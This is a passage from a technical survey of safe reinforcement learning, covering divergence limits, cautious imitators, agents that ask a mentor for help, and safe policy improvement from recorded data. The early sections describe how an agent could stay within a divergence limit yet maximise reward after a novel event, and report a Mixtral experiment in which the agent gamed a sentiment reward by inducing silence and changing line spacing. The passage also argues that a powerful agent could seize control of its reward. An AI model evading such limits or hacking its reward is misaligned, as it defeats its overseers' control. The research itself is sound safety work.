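Machine learning engineers more often limit the Kullback-Leibler divergence from a reference policy, which measures how much evidence an observer would expect to get that the agent and not the reference is choosing the actions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^h)=\sum_a\pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi^h(a)}.$$

Divergence calculated with the natural logarithm is measured in nats. A quantilizer with $q=0.01$ has a divergence of at most $\ln100$, or 4.6 nats, because none of its actions is more than 100 times as likely as the human's. An agent limited only to a divergence of 4.6 nats can make one action far more than 100 times as likely, because the limit applies to an average. If the human does something once in a million decisions, this limit allows the agent to do it 38% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the quantilizer. Even a limit of 0.1 nats allows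 about 1.2%.

A divergence limit excludes anything the human would never do, because the divergence is infinite if the agent gives such an action positive probability. A limit on total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two policies give to any event, doesn't exclude these actions. With a limit of 0.01, the agent could do something 1% of the time that the human would never do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that under a total variation limit the agent raises the probability only of actions that maximise its utility. Those are the wrong actions to make more likely if maximising that utility is the danger.

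### When the human policy is a learned prediction

When Cohen and colleagues wrote their paper, divergence limits were standard in fine-tuning language models. The reference there is a model that learned to predict human text, not a human. The paper is about what happens to the limit when an imitator replaces the human.

Suppose a person never pulls the emergency release on the robot. An imitator trained on too little data to rule this action out gives it a probability of 0.5%. The imitator is still excellent by the usual measure of imitation, since $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^h\|\text{imitator})$ is only 0.005 nats. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it, but its divergence from the person is infinite because it pulls the release once in 200 steps on average. Quantilizers have the same problem: with $q=0.01$ and this imitator as the base distribution, the agent could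 pull the release half the time.

Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result for an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable policy and gives more prior weight to those with shorter programs. Let $E$ again be an event that has never happened, such as the first delivery on a 29 February. For each program that might describe the human's policy, there is a slightly longer one that behaves identically until $E$ and then maximises the agent's utility. If the additional instructions take $\Delta$ bits, the longer program has at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the prior weight of the original. Both make the same predictions before $E$, so observing the human until then can't change this ratio. When $E$ occurs, the imitator must therefore still assign a probability of roughly at least $2^{-\Delta}$ to the human starting to maximise the agent's utility.

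An agent can exploit this by waiting for $E$ and then maximising. Its total divergence from the imitator is at most about $\Delta$ bits, no matter how long it continues. If $\Delta$ is 100, the limit is 69 nats in total, or an average of 0.00007 nats per step over a million steps, so a per-step limit could miss the change completely. $\Delta$ depends on the length of the description needed to specify the utility function, the event and a target level of performance. A utility function that just adds up rewards has a very short description.

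More training data helps very little, since the human in the data never experienced $E$. Cohen and colleagues prove that as the data grow, the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't happened yet grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The result is a problem only if near-maximal utility is harmful. They argue that this is likely for a powerful agent, which could get the most reward by taking control of how people assign it.

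Another experiment tested the idea on Mixtral, an openly available language model. Mixtral played a student in a conversation, and an agent built on the same model played the teacher. The agent earned more reward when an automatic sentiment classifier rated the student's replies as more positive. The agent's total divergence from ordinary Mixtral was capped at 10 nats per conversation in some runs and 20 in others.

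When allowed 20 nats of divergence from ordinary Mixtral, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the classifier scored as neutral, with a reward of 0.5. Most of the divergence came early in the conversation. Once both sides had fallen silent, Mixtral assigned a high probability to further silence, so staying silent added almost no divergence. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which left room for more replies and therefore more rewards. With 10 nats, it only partly succeeded in creating this silence. When another language model compared pairs of conversations, it rated ordinary Mixtral above the 20-nat agent in 89% of cases and above the 10-nat agent in 85%.

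A policy can stay within 10 nats by doing something that the reference does about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues think that real teachers would repeatedly ignore a student less often than that, so the agent was probably further from human behaviour than from Mixtral's, but nobody measured how often teachers do this. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the 20-nat agent's replies were empty more often, although its average divergence per word was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend tracking the total divergence.

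The experiment confirms only part of the theory. Mixtral isn't an ideal Bayesian imitator, and silence is simple for reasons unrelated to maximising reward. The researchers also did only seven training runs and discarded one because the agent had learned too little. But the agent did steer the imitator into a simple pattern that people would rarely produce, while staying within a strict limit.

The paper later appeared at the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. A commenter on the forum post *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* suggested applying the limit at several scales, so that the agent's text would have to look normal both word by word and in summary. A summary of the silent lessons would look odd even though each empty reply is unsurprising given the previous one. The commenter wasn't sure that odd summaries would get low probabilities. The proposal would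 also need a model of normal summaries, and that model could be wrong about new situations in the same way as the original imitator.

### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that applies the worst-case idea to the human's policy rather than to the world. It keeps a set of the most plausible models of the human and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the remaining probability is the chance that the imitator asks for help.

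Suppose the robot has two equally plausible models of its driver:

| Route | First model | Second model | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.6 |
| Bridge | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.3 |
| Quay | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Ask the driver | – | – | – | 0.1 |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator would use the average and take the quay 5% of the time, even if the first model is true, whereas the cautious imitator would never take it. As long as the true model is in the set, the cautious imitator is no more likely than the human to take any given action. An agent's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the human, so limiting the first also limits the second. If the true model had positive prior weight, the designer can make it as unlikely as desired that the true model ever leaves the set by keeping more models.

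If the agent finds that no policy stays within the limit, it has to refuse to act or ask a person. Earlier work by Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda shows that the imitator's requests for help become rarer, since the sum of the cubes of the query probabilities is finite. If that sum is 1, the imitator makes at most 10,000 requests on average in the first million steps. Cohen and colleagues accept that a strict limit may prevent an agent from performing at the highest level.

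Nobody knew how to build such an imitator efficiently when they wrote, so they could not test it. They mention training several models and using the lowest probability any of them gives, but hesitate to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic. Models trained on the same data may all give a small positive probability to something the human would never do, and the minimum would then be positive too.

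## Finite-time guarantees when mistakes cannot be undone

The theorems for BoMAI, Mentee and the pessimistic agent hold only in the limit and don't count damage already done. A company that wants 100,000 deliveries needs to know how many more parcels a courier robot may lose than a driver who starts from the same depot, and how often the robot will ask for help. A finite-time guarantee covers both by bounding the regret and the number of queries after $T$ steps. The proofs need assumptions that the limit theorems don't.

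### An agent that delegates when a move may be a trap

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, proved a regret bound for an agent that asks for help in an environment with traps, and knew of no earlier bound of this kind. The environment is a Markov decision process with finitely many states. The agent starts with $N$ equally likely hypotheses, one of which must be true. Each hypothesis combines transition probabilities with a policy for the mentor, whom Kosoy calls the advisor.

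The mentor must meet two conditions in every state. They never take an action that lowers the best long-run value still attainable, so they never enter a trap. There is also at least one action, optimal in the long run, that they take with probability greater than $\varepsilon$. Kosoy calls such a mentor $\varepsilon$-sane.

At the start of each interval of fixed length, the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its credences and adopts the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor might take that action under every hypothesis it still considers. If so, the action can't lead into a trap under any of them. Otherwise, the agent asks the mentor. It also drops any hypothesis whose credence falls below a threshold $\eta$, so that it doesn't keep asking forever because of a far-fetched danger.

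Suppose the courier robot starts with two hypotheses. In the first, the quay road is safe and is the best route, and the driver takes it on 10% of trips and the main road on the rest. In the second, anyone who takes the quay road ends up in the harbour, so the driver always takes the main road. Whenever the robot draws the first hypothesis, it would take the quay road, but it asks the driver to choose because the driver would never go that way under the second hypothesis. If the driver takes the quay road even once, the second hypothesis is ruled out and the robot can use that road every time. If the driver keeps choosing the main road, the robot with $\eta=0.01$ drops the first hypothesis after 44 of these choices. When the quay road is in fact safe, the probability of this error is $0.9^{44}$, or about 1%.

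The robot can eventually perform much better than its driver. If 90% of parcels arrive on time via the quay and 60% via the main road, the driver averages 63% and the robot approaches 90%. Kosoy measures regret against the best policy, not the mentor. An agent that always asked the mentor would fail this test, because in an environment without traps even a person who picks actions at random can be $\varepsilon$-sane, and copying that person would earn far less than the optimum.

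With values normalised to lie between 0 and 1, and $\gamma$ close enough to 1, the regret from the starting state is at most

$$C\left[N^6\ln N\left(\frac1\varepsilon+|\mathcal A|\right)(\bar t+1)(1-\gamma)\right]^{1/4}.$$

Here $C$ is an unspecified constant, $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions, and $\bar t$ is roughly how much reward the agent can lose from a recoverable mistake. The horizon is about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. A horizon 16 times as long halves the bound, but if the number of hypotheses doubles, the horizon must be more than 64 times as long to keep the bound the same. With ten hypotheses, four actions, $\varepsilon=0.1$, $\bar t=5$ and $C=1$, the horizon must be about two trillion steps for the bound to fall to 0.1. The bound in this theorem depends explicitly on the number of hypotheses rather than the number of states, although Plaut and colleagues describe Kosoy's bound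 as linear in the number of states.

The number of queries grows only as $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$, so a horizon 10,000 times as long allows about ten times as many. As with BoMAI, the agent has only a finite amount to learn, here $\ln N$ nats. When it queries the mentor, hypotheses with a combined credence of at least $\eta$ disagree with the rest about what the mentor might do, so the answer is informative on average. For $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\eta=0.001$, Kosoy's inequality gives at least 0.000038 nats per query. With ten hypotheses, the agent therefore makes at most about 61,000 queries on average, as long as it keeps the true hypothesis. The probability that it drops the true hypothesis is at most $\eta(N-1)$, which is 0.9% here. Raising $\eta$ to 0.01 lowers the limit on queries to about 6,100 but raises the limit on this risk to 9%.

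The designer has to choose $\eta$ and the interval length in advance for a particular discount. The larger obstacle is that the list of hypotheses must be finite and include correct hypotheses about both the world and the mentor.

### Survival as a product

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, do without a list of world-models and consider only the danger of irreparable harm. At each step, the agent sees an input $x_t$ and chooses an action $y_t$. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the probability of getting through the step without a catastrophe, given that none has happened so far. The product of the payoffs is therefore the probability of surviving all $T$ steps, and the regret is the difference between two such products:

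$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t\big(x_t,\pi^h(x_t)\big)-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t).$$

An agent with a 0.001 risk of being destroyed at each step has an average payoff of 0.999, but its probability of surviving 1,000 steps is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 0.37. An agent that is safe for 999 steps and certain to be destroyed in the remaining one has the same average payoff and no chance of surviving. For a 99% chance of surviving 1,000 steps, the risk per step has to be about 0.00001.

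Sublinear regret on the sum of payoffs is therefore much too weak. If an agent's risk is $1/\sqrt T$ per step and its mentor takes no risk, the agent's average shortfall goes to zero as $T$ grows. But with $T=10{,}000$, the agent survives with probability $0.99^{10000}$, or about $10^{-44}$. Plaut and colleagues instead require the total expected regret to go to zero. This is possible even though risks add up during a run, because the agent knows $T$ and can be more cautious from the start when the run is longer.

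The difference between products can be small even for an agent that is certain to be destroyed. A mentor who takes a risk of 0.001 per step survives 10,000 steps with probability 0.000045, so such an agent has a regret of only 0.000045. Plaut and colleagues answer that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid the application if no such person exists. Their sequel, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, compares the logarithms of the two products instead. This fixes the problem, but the bound then requires that no action is certain to be fatal.

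### Why occasional queries can fail

The agent never observes the payoffs, because in reality we see whether a catastrophe happened and not how likely it was. It learns only what the mentor would do in the inputs it asks about. To use an answer elsewhere, it needs some assumption about similar situations. Plaut and colleagues represent inputs as points in an $n$-dimensional space and assume that, for some number $L$,

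$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^h(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^h(x'))\big|\le L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

They call this local generalization. If the agent faces input $x$ and does what the mentor would do in $x'$, its chance of survival changes by at most $L$ times the distance between $x$ and $x'$. In the sequel's example, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good representation would have to place the two spots far apart. The agent doesn't need to know $L$ or the representation, but it must be able to measure how far an input is from the nearest relevant earlier one.

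Plaut and colleagues prove that, even with this assumption, the worst-case regret in the general problem approaches 1 if the number of queries grows more slowly than $T$. This means that in the worst case the agent almost certainly doesn't survive, even though the mentor is certain to.

Their construction divides the interval from 0 to 1 into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and learning which one gives no information about the other sections. The wrong action is harmless at the edges of a section and most dangerous in the middle, where local generalization limits the risk to $L$ times half the section's width. With 10,000 sections and $L=1$, the wrong action carries an average risk of 0.000025. An agent that makes 1,000 queries in a million steps has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. It guesses wrong in about half of them, so it takes the wrong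 action on about 450,000 steps. On average this leads to about 11 fatal errors, and the agent's chance of surviving is about one in 77,000.

The adversary needs many more sections than queries but far fewer sections than steps. With a million sections, the agent would have to guess almost everywhere, but each wrong action would be so mild that the agent would still survive with probability at least 0.61.

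### A mentor whose policy is learnable

The construction works because the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. Plaut and colleagues rule this out by assuming the policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn if no mistake were fatal. They measure the difficulty of learning in two ways.

The VC dimension of a class is the largest number of inputs on which its policies can produce every combination of two actions. For example, the class of rules of the form "use the quay if the temperature is above $\theta$" has VC dimension 1. At any single temperature, some of these rules use the quay and others avoid it, but no rule uses the quay at the colder of two temperatures and avoids it at the warmer. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that an adversary who chooses the inputs can force. It is infinite for this class, because the adversary can always pick a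 new temperature between those where the agent knows to avoid the quay and those where it knows to use it.

The theorem holds if the Littlestone dimension is finite, or if the VC dimension is finite and the inputs are $\sigma$-smooth. Smoothness means no set of inputs is more than $1/\sigma$ times as likely as it is under a fixed reference distribution, such as a uniform one. For example, temperatures can meet this condition if the weather is random, but not if an adversary picks them exactly.

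The algorithm uses a standard method called Hedge to keep mistakes rare and a distance check to limit the harm from each one. Hedge gives a weight to each policy in a finite list that approximates the class, lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the mentor's answers, and draws a policy with probability proportional to its weight. The agent then compares the current input with earlier unfamiliar inputs in which the mentor chose the action that this policy proposes. If none of them is close enough, the agent asks the mentor. For example, the robot may use the quay at 6 degrees without help if the driver did so at 5.9, even if Hedge has picked the wrong policy.

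The total shortfall goes to zero for the sum of payoffs as well as for the product, which is a stronger result than the objective required. The agent never sees the payoffs, so the same run satisfies the bounds for every payoff function that local generalization allows.

### How many queries for how much risk

The sequel splits the argument into separate steps, which makes the trade-off between regret and queries easier to see. The agent asks in about $k$ randomly chosen steps and trains its policy only on those answers. A good learner makes few mistakes on them, and because they are a fair sample of all $T$ steps, it makes about $T/k$ times as many overall. If $m$ is the expected number of mistakes, $d$ the VC dimension, $\rho$ the distance at which an input counts as unfamiliar and $D$ the largest distance between inputs, then, up to constant factors,

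$$m\lesssim\frac Tk\Big(d\ln k+\frac1\sigma\Big),\qquad \text{added risk}\le L\rho m,\qquad \text{queries}\lesssim k+m+\frac{|\mathcal A|D^n}{\rho^n}.$$

This example has a million steps, two actions, one-dimensional inputs and $\rho=0.0001$, with $L$, $d$, $\sigma$, $D$ and the hidden constants all set to 1. With $k=100{,}000$, the agent makes about 125 mistakes and asks about 120,000 times, and its added risk over the million steps is at most about 0.0125. With $k=10{,}000$, it asks only about 31,000 times, but the added risk can reach 0.10.

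A smaller $\rho$ makes each mistake less harmful, but the agent then treats more inputs as unfamiliar. The last term of the query bound is 20,000 in one dimension and 200 million in two, so in two dimensions the agent could query at every one of the million steps.

The published settings balance these terms as $T$ grows. The next table shows what they give for a million steps if we keep only the powers of $T$.

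| Dimensions of the input | Regret, 2024 | Share of steps with a query, 2024 | Regret, sequel | Share of steps with a query, sequel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10% | 0.03 | 3% |
| 2 | 0.06 | 25% | 0.10 | 10% |
| 10 | 0.52 | 72% | 0.53 | 53% |

A camera image has far more than ten dimensions. Unless the agent can reduce its situation to a few relevant numbers, the theorem allows it to ask almost all the time for any realistic $T$.

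### From surviving to earning reward

An agent can survive by never leaving the depot, so a guarantee of survival does not guarantee reward. The 2024 paper left open whether an agent could also earn nearly as much reward as its mentor when some actions are irreversible, without resets and with a vanishing rate of queries. The sequel shows that it can, under similar assumptions. Plaut and colleagues measure regret against the mentor over $T$ steps, with agent and mentor starting from the same distribution.

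The regret can be split into two parts by introducing a third total, the reward for taking the mentor's actions in the states the agent visits. The action-based part compares the mentor's and the agent's actions in those states. The state-based part compares the states the mentor would have reached with those the agent reached. If an agent pulls a lever that ends all reward, its later loss is entirely state-based.

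To bound the state-based part, Plaut and colleagues choose payoffs that stand for transition probabilities and apply the survival guarantee to them. This works because the guarantee holds for all admissible payoffs at once. An agent that avoids catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor, for every such choice, must reach nearly the same distribution of states. The reward regret is then at most $T+1$ times the total survival regret. For the algorithm above, this gives

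$$\mathrm{Regret}(T)=O\Big(L\,T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\big(d\log T+\tfrac1\sigma\big)\Big),$$

and the number of queries grows with the same power of $T$.

In one dimension, with $L$, $d$, $\sigma$ and the hidden constant all equal to 1, the bound allows an average loss of 0.47 per step over a million steps and 0.03 over a trillion. In ten dimensions, halving the average loss takes more than four million times as many steps.

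The smoothness assumption also fits traps poorly. If a wrong move leads with certainty to one particular state, the reference distribution must give that state some weight. If that weight is 0.01, $1/\sigma$ is at least 100. Requiring the policy class to have finite Littlestone dimension instead avoids this problem, but it rules out even the simple temperature rules.

Unlike Kosoy's agent, this one doesn't learn from rewards. It tries to predict what the mentor would do, so its target is only as good as the mentor. But the theorem doesn't require a safe mentor or a finite number of states. Plaut and colleagues concede that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It needs perfectly accurate distances between states, which is like having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and nobody knows how to build one.

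### General environments, and agents without a mentor

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* returns to general environments. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's world-models also allow a reward of $-L$. Once the agent is used to good rewards, it can gain little by trying something new and could lose a lot. It maximises expected value under its mixture of world-models, but a mentor takes over for a step whenever that value is $-1$ or lower. The agent also starts longer periods of mentor control at random, with probability $t^{-1/3}$ at step $t$, and each lasts $\ln t/(6(1-\gamma))$ steps.

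The fraction of steps that the mentor controls goes to zero, but slowly. With $\gamma=0.99$, a stretch of mentor control that begins around step 1,000,000 lasts about 230 steps, and the agent then acts for about 100 steps before the next stretch, so the mentor controls about 70% of steps. Around step $10^{12}$, it controls about 4%.

Finite-time bounds are hard to prove in such environments partly because an agent's confidence in a statement about its whole future, such as "no reward will ever be negative", can grow more slowly than any computable function. The new proof uses statements about the near future, in which the agent typically becomes confident much sooner. It shows that the agent hands over control for safety reasons at most $\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac1{w(\mu)}$ times on average, however long it runs.

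The performance theorem compares the agent with its mentors only from the agent's own history. A separate safety theorem partly addresses this limitation. It shows that the agent's own plan is never the first to cause an event $E$ if $L\ge2^{K(E)+C}$ for some constant $C$, where $K(E)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises $E$. A mentor may still cause $E$.

Meeting both goals takes a very long time. If $K(E)+C$ is only 30, $L$ has to be about a billion. The performance bound limits the sum of squared shortfalls, and one of its terms is $6(L+1)^2T^{2/3}$. The sum can't exceed $T$, so with this $L$ the bound is uninformative until $T$ exceeds about $2\times10^{56}$. A smaller $L$ makes the bound useful sooner but protects against fewer events. The agent is also uncomputable.

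An agent without a mentor may still have the option of doing nothing. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent with an existing policy that works in familiar situations. At each step it either follows this policy, for a reward that is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative, or abstains and receives 0. They prove sublinear regret against the better of the two choices at every step when inputs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. Caution can't help if all inputs are very unfamiliar. In their example with 1,000 steps and $L=1$, a single attempt may lose 999 in reward, while never trying may miss out on 1,000. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, similarly let an imitator stop when its demonstrations no longer show how to act.

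The table lists what each result assumes and promises, with only the powers of $T$ or $1-\gamma$ in the rates.

| Result | Mentor | Environment | Models or policies | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | Avoids traps and takes a best action with probability above $\varepsilon$ | Finitely many states, traps allowed | $N$ hypotheses, including the true one | Normalised regret against the optimum of $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$, with $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$ queries |
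| Plaut and colleagues, survival | Any fixed policy with local generalization | Arbitrary or smooth inputs | Known class with finite Littlestone dimension, or finite VC dimension if inputs are smooth | Total survival regret of $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$, with $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$ queries |
| Plaut and colleagues, reward | Any fixed policy with local generalization | Fully observed Markov decision process, traps and infinitely many states allowed | As in the row above | Regret against the mentor from the start, and queries, of $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ |
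| *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* | One or more, trusted to be safe | General, with no negative rewards | Countably many world-models, including the true one | Close to the best mentor, from the agent's own history, at all but about $T^{2/3}$ steps |
| Liaw and Plaut | None, but abstaining is safe | Independent inputs from a fixed distribution | One existing policy whose reward changes gradually with the input | Sublinear regret against the better of acting and abstaining |

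## Matching or exceeding humans from recorded behaviour

A delivery company may have no driver free to mentor an agent but still have years of recordings of its drivers' trips. An agent that learns only from these recordings can't ask questions or try anything out before it starts work, so it can learn how well the drivers perform only from the data. If the recordings include rewards, the agent can look for improvements and check them against the rewards the drivers received. If they show only what the drivers did, the agent has to do as well as the drivers on a reward it can't observe.

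### Safe policy improvement

Suppose first that the recordings include rewards. The human policy $\pi^h$ that produced them is the baseline, and the agent needs a policy $\pi$ that satisfies

$$P\big(V^{\pi}_{M}\ge V^{\pi^h}_{M}-\zeta\;\big|\;\text{data}\big)\ge 1-\delta .$$

Here $M$ is the unknown environment, $\zeta$ is a small margin and $\delta$ is a small probability of failure. Researchers call this safe policy improvement. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) starts from a version in which the agent picks the policy with the highest expected value among those that meet the condition. Both values in the condition are measured from the first step. The probability is a credence over environments, given a prior and the recordings, so a bad prior can invalidate this guarantee too.

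The obvious method is to estimate the environment from the recordings and choose the best policy in that estimate. Suppose the log contains 1,000 trips by one driver:

| Route | Recorded trips | On time |
|---|---|---|
| Quay | 10 | 90% |
| Underpass | 90 | 80% |
| Bridge | 300 | 60% |
| Main road | 600 | 50% |

The quay looks best, but only ten trips support this. If its true success rate were 60%, at least nine out of ten parcels would still arrive on time in about 5% of logs. A realistic environment has many rarely tried actions, and a method that chooses the action with the highest estimate tends to choose one that did well by chance. With 100 actions like this one, the chance that at least one does this well is 99%.

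Another method reweights the recorded trips by how likely the new policy would have been to produce them, without needing a model of the environment. But few long recordings resemble what a new policy would do. A driver who turns at random at 20 junctions follows any particular route about once in a million trips. Laroche and colleagues cite a result that the data these methods need can grow exponentially with the horizon.

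### Comparing both policies in the same world

Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, keep every environment that is close enough to the estimate. If the log contains $N(x,a)$ observations of action $a$ in state $x$, they allow the transition probabilities to differ from the estimated ones by a total of at most

$$e(x,a)=\sqrt{\frac{2}{N(x,a)}\ln\frac{|\mathcal X||\mathcal A|2^{|\mathcal X|}}{\delta}},$$

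where $|\mathcal X|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The true environment is then in the set with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 25 states, four actions and $\delta=0.05$, 100 observations give an error of 0.71, on a scale where the largest possible difference is 2. Reducing the error to 0.1 takes about 5,000 observations of each action in each state.

The usual test accepts a new policy only if its lowest value in this set is at least as high as the human's highest value. Suppose the recordings leave two worlds possible, one with a mild winter and one with a hard winter:

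| | Mild winter | Hard winter |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Agent | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Difference | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The agent is better in both worlds, but the test rejects it because it compares the agent's 0.25 in a hard winter with the human's 0.80 in a mild one. Even the human's own policy fails, since its 0.20 in a hard winter is less than 0.80. The comparison makes no sense because the agent and the human would face the same winter.

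Comparing only the two worst cases would be wrong in the other direction. A policy worth 0.30 in both worlds has a better worst case than the human, whose worst case is 0.20, but it is worth 0.50 less than the human's policy if the winter is mild. An agent that plans for the worst plausible world could choose such a policy.

Petrik and colleagues instead subtract the human's value from the agent's within each world and maximise the smallest difference:

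$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\xi\in\Xi}\big(V^{\pi}_{\xi}-V^{\pi^h}_{\xi}\big).$$

A policy's improvement in an environment is its expected return minus the human's. Minimising robust baseline regret means choosing the policy whose smallest improvement across a set $\Xi$ of possible environments is largest. The human's own policy has an improvement of 0 in every environment, so the chosen policy's smallest improvement can't be negative. If the true environment is in $\Xi$, the chosen policy therefore performs at least as well as the human.

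In one of their examples, a new policy gains 1 more than the baseline policy in a state that the data describe precisely. Both policies then move to an uncertain state worth either 10 or −10. The usual test compares the new policy's worst case, −9, with the baseline's best case, 10, and rejects the new policy even though it is better by 1 whichever value is correct.

The best policy may need to choose randomly between actions. Suppose the human earns 2 in the first world and 1 in the second. Action A would earn 3 and 1, and action B would earn 2 and 2, so each improves on the human in only one world. Choosing between them with a fair coin toss earns 2.5 and 1.5 on average, which is 0.5 more than the human earns in each world.

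The drawback is that finding the best policy is NP-hard, as Petrik and colleagues prove, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Their practical algorithm assumes that the data perfectly describe the results of the human's own actions. This is reasonable for a person who always does the same thing in the same state. But Laroche and colleagues point out that if the human takes each available action some of the time, the algorithm treats all its estimates as exact and becomes the same as the obvious method.

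Petrik and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated website customers and on trading energy with a battery. When there was little customer data, the algorithm clearly outperformed the other methods, while simply trusting the estimated model could be much worse than the baseline. It also did best in most of the energy tests, although those results are averages over only five runs. Neither baseline was a person, and the one in the energy problem was the solution to a simplified version with three price levels instead of ten.

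### Copying the human where data are thin

Laroche and colleagues use a simpler rule based on a threshold $N_\wedge$. If the log contains fewer than $N_\wedge$ observations of an action in a state, the agent takes that action there with the same probability as the human did. It gives the remaining probability to the action it estimates to be best among those with at least $N_\wedge$ observations.

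In the log of 1,000 trips, a threshold of 50 affects only the quay. The robot takes the quay on 1% of its trips, as the driver did, and the underpass on the other 99%. Based on the estimates in the log, its share of parcels on time rises from 56% to 80%. The quay may be much better or worse than its ten trips suggest, but the difference would affect the robot and the driver equally. A quantilizer, by contrast, could take the quay many times as often as the driver.

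The guarantee holds with probability $1-\delta$ for the margin

$$\zeta=\frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\ln\frac{2|\mathcal X||\mathcal A|2^{|\mathcal X|}}{\delta}}-\big(V^{\pi}_{\widehat M}-V^{\pi^h}_{\widehat M}\big),$$

where $\widehat M$ is the estimated environment and $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible total reward, without the normalisation by $1-\gamma$. The larger the improvement in the estimate, the smaller the margin. Unlike the earlier bounds for a policy that trusts the estimate everywhere, this one doesn't require enough data on every action, because the designer sets $N_\wedge$ and the agent copies the human elsewhere.

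The formula still requires a lot of data. With 25 states, four actions, $V_{\max}=1$, $\gamma=0.95$ and $\delta=0.05$, the first term falls to 0.1 only when $N_\wedge$ is about 33 million. No realistic log would reach that threshold, so the robot would copy its driver everywhere. Laroche and colleagues therefore tune the threshold to be high enough for safety and low enough to allow some improvement.

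They tested the method in simulations that included a grid of 25 cells. They generated a new set of recordings 100,000 times and measured the average over all runs and over the worst 1%. They report that the method did better than existing algorithms by both measures. The usual worst-case test failed every time in these experiments, so methods that relied on it would always have kept the baseline.

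A variant lets the agent take poorly observed actions less often than the human, but never more often. If the quay had a bad record over ten trips, the robot could stop using it. This variant has no proof of safety, since a good action may also look bad over ten trips, but it was even safer than the original in the experiments. In *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) replace the threshold with a gradual limit, so that the less certain the estimate for an action, the less the agent may change that action's probability. They prove that the resulting agent is still safe, though less conservative.

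All of these rules need the probability that the human takes each action in a given state. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) estimates these probabilities from the same recordings. This works best in states where the recordings include many of the human's choices. If the recordings come from several drivers, the baseline is a blend of their behaviour, and an agent that beats the blend may still be worse than the best driver.

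### Matching a human on an unknown reward

Recordings of driving seldom include a score for each moment. Abbeel and Ng observe in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) that they can drive competently but couldn't confidently write down a reward function for driving well. Listing what matters, such as collisions, speed and distance from the kerb, is easier than saying how much each factor matters.

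They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of $k$ known features of the state, $R(s)=w\cdot\phi(s)$. Each feature lies between 0 and 1, and the absolute values of the unknown weights add up to at most 1. A policy's feature expectations are the discounted averages of its features:

$$\mu(\pi)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\phi(s_t)\Big].$$

Abbeel and Ng leave out the factor $1-\gamma$, which keeps the averages between 0 and 1 here. Expectations of sums are sums of expectations, so the value of a policy is $w\cdot\mu(\pi)$. If the agent's feature expectations are within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the human's, then

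$$\big|V^{\pi}-V^{\pi^h}\big|=\big|w\cdot\big(\mu(\pi)-\mu(\pi^h)\big)\big|\le\|w\|_2\,\big\|\mu(\pi)-\mu(\pi^h)\big\|_2\le\varepsilon .$$

The first inequality is Cauchy-Schwarz. The second holds because the length of $w$ can't exceed the sum of the absolute values of its weights. The agent therefore matches the human without knowing the weights.

Suppose a courier's features are punctuality and undamaged parcels, and a human driver averages (0.6, 0.7). A robot that averages (0.58, 0.72) is 0.028 away from the driver, so their values differ by at most 0.028 under any allowed weighting.

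To find such a policy, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm finds the weights under which the human beats all the policies found so far by the largest margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the list and repeats until the margin is at most $\varepsilon$. The agent can then pick a policy from the list at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that make its average features match the human's, even if no single policy does. The weights from the last round need not resemble the true ones.

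The human's feature expectations also have to come from a limited number of recordings. With the averages scaled as above, it is enough to have

$$m\ge\frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

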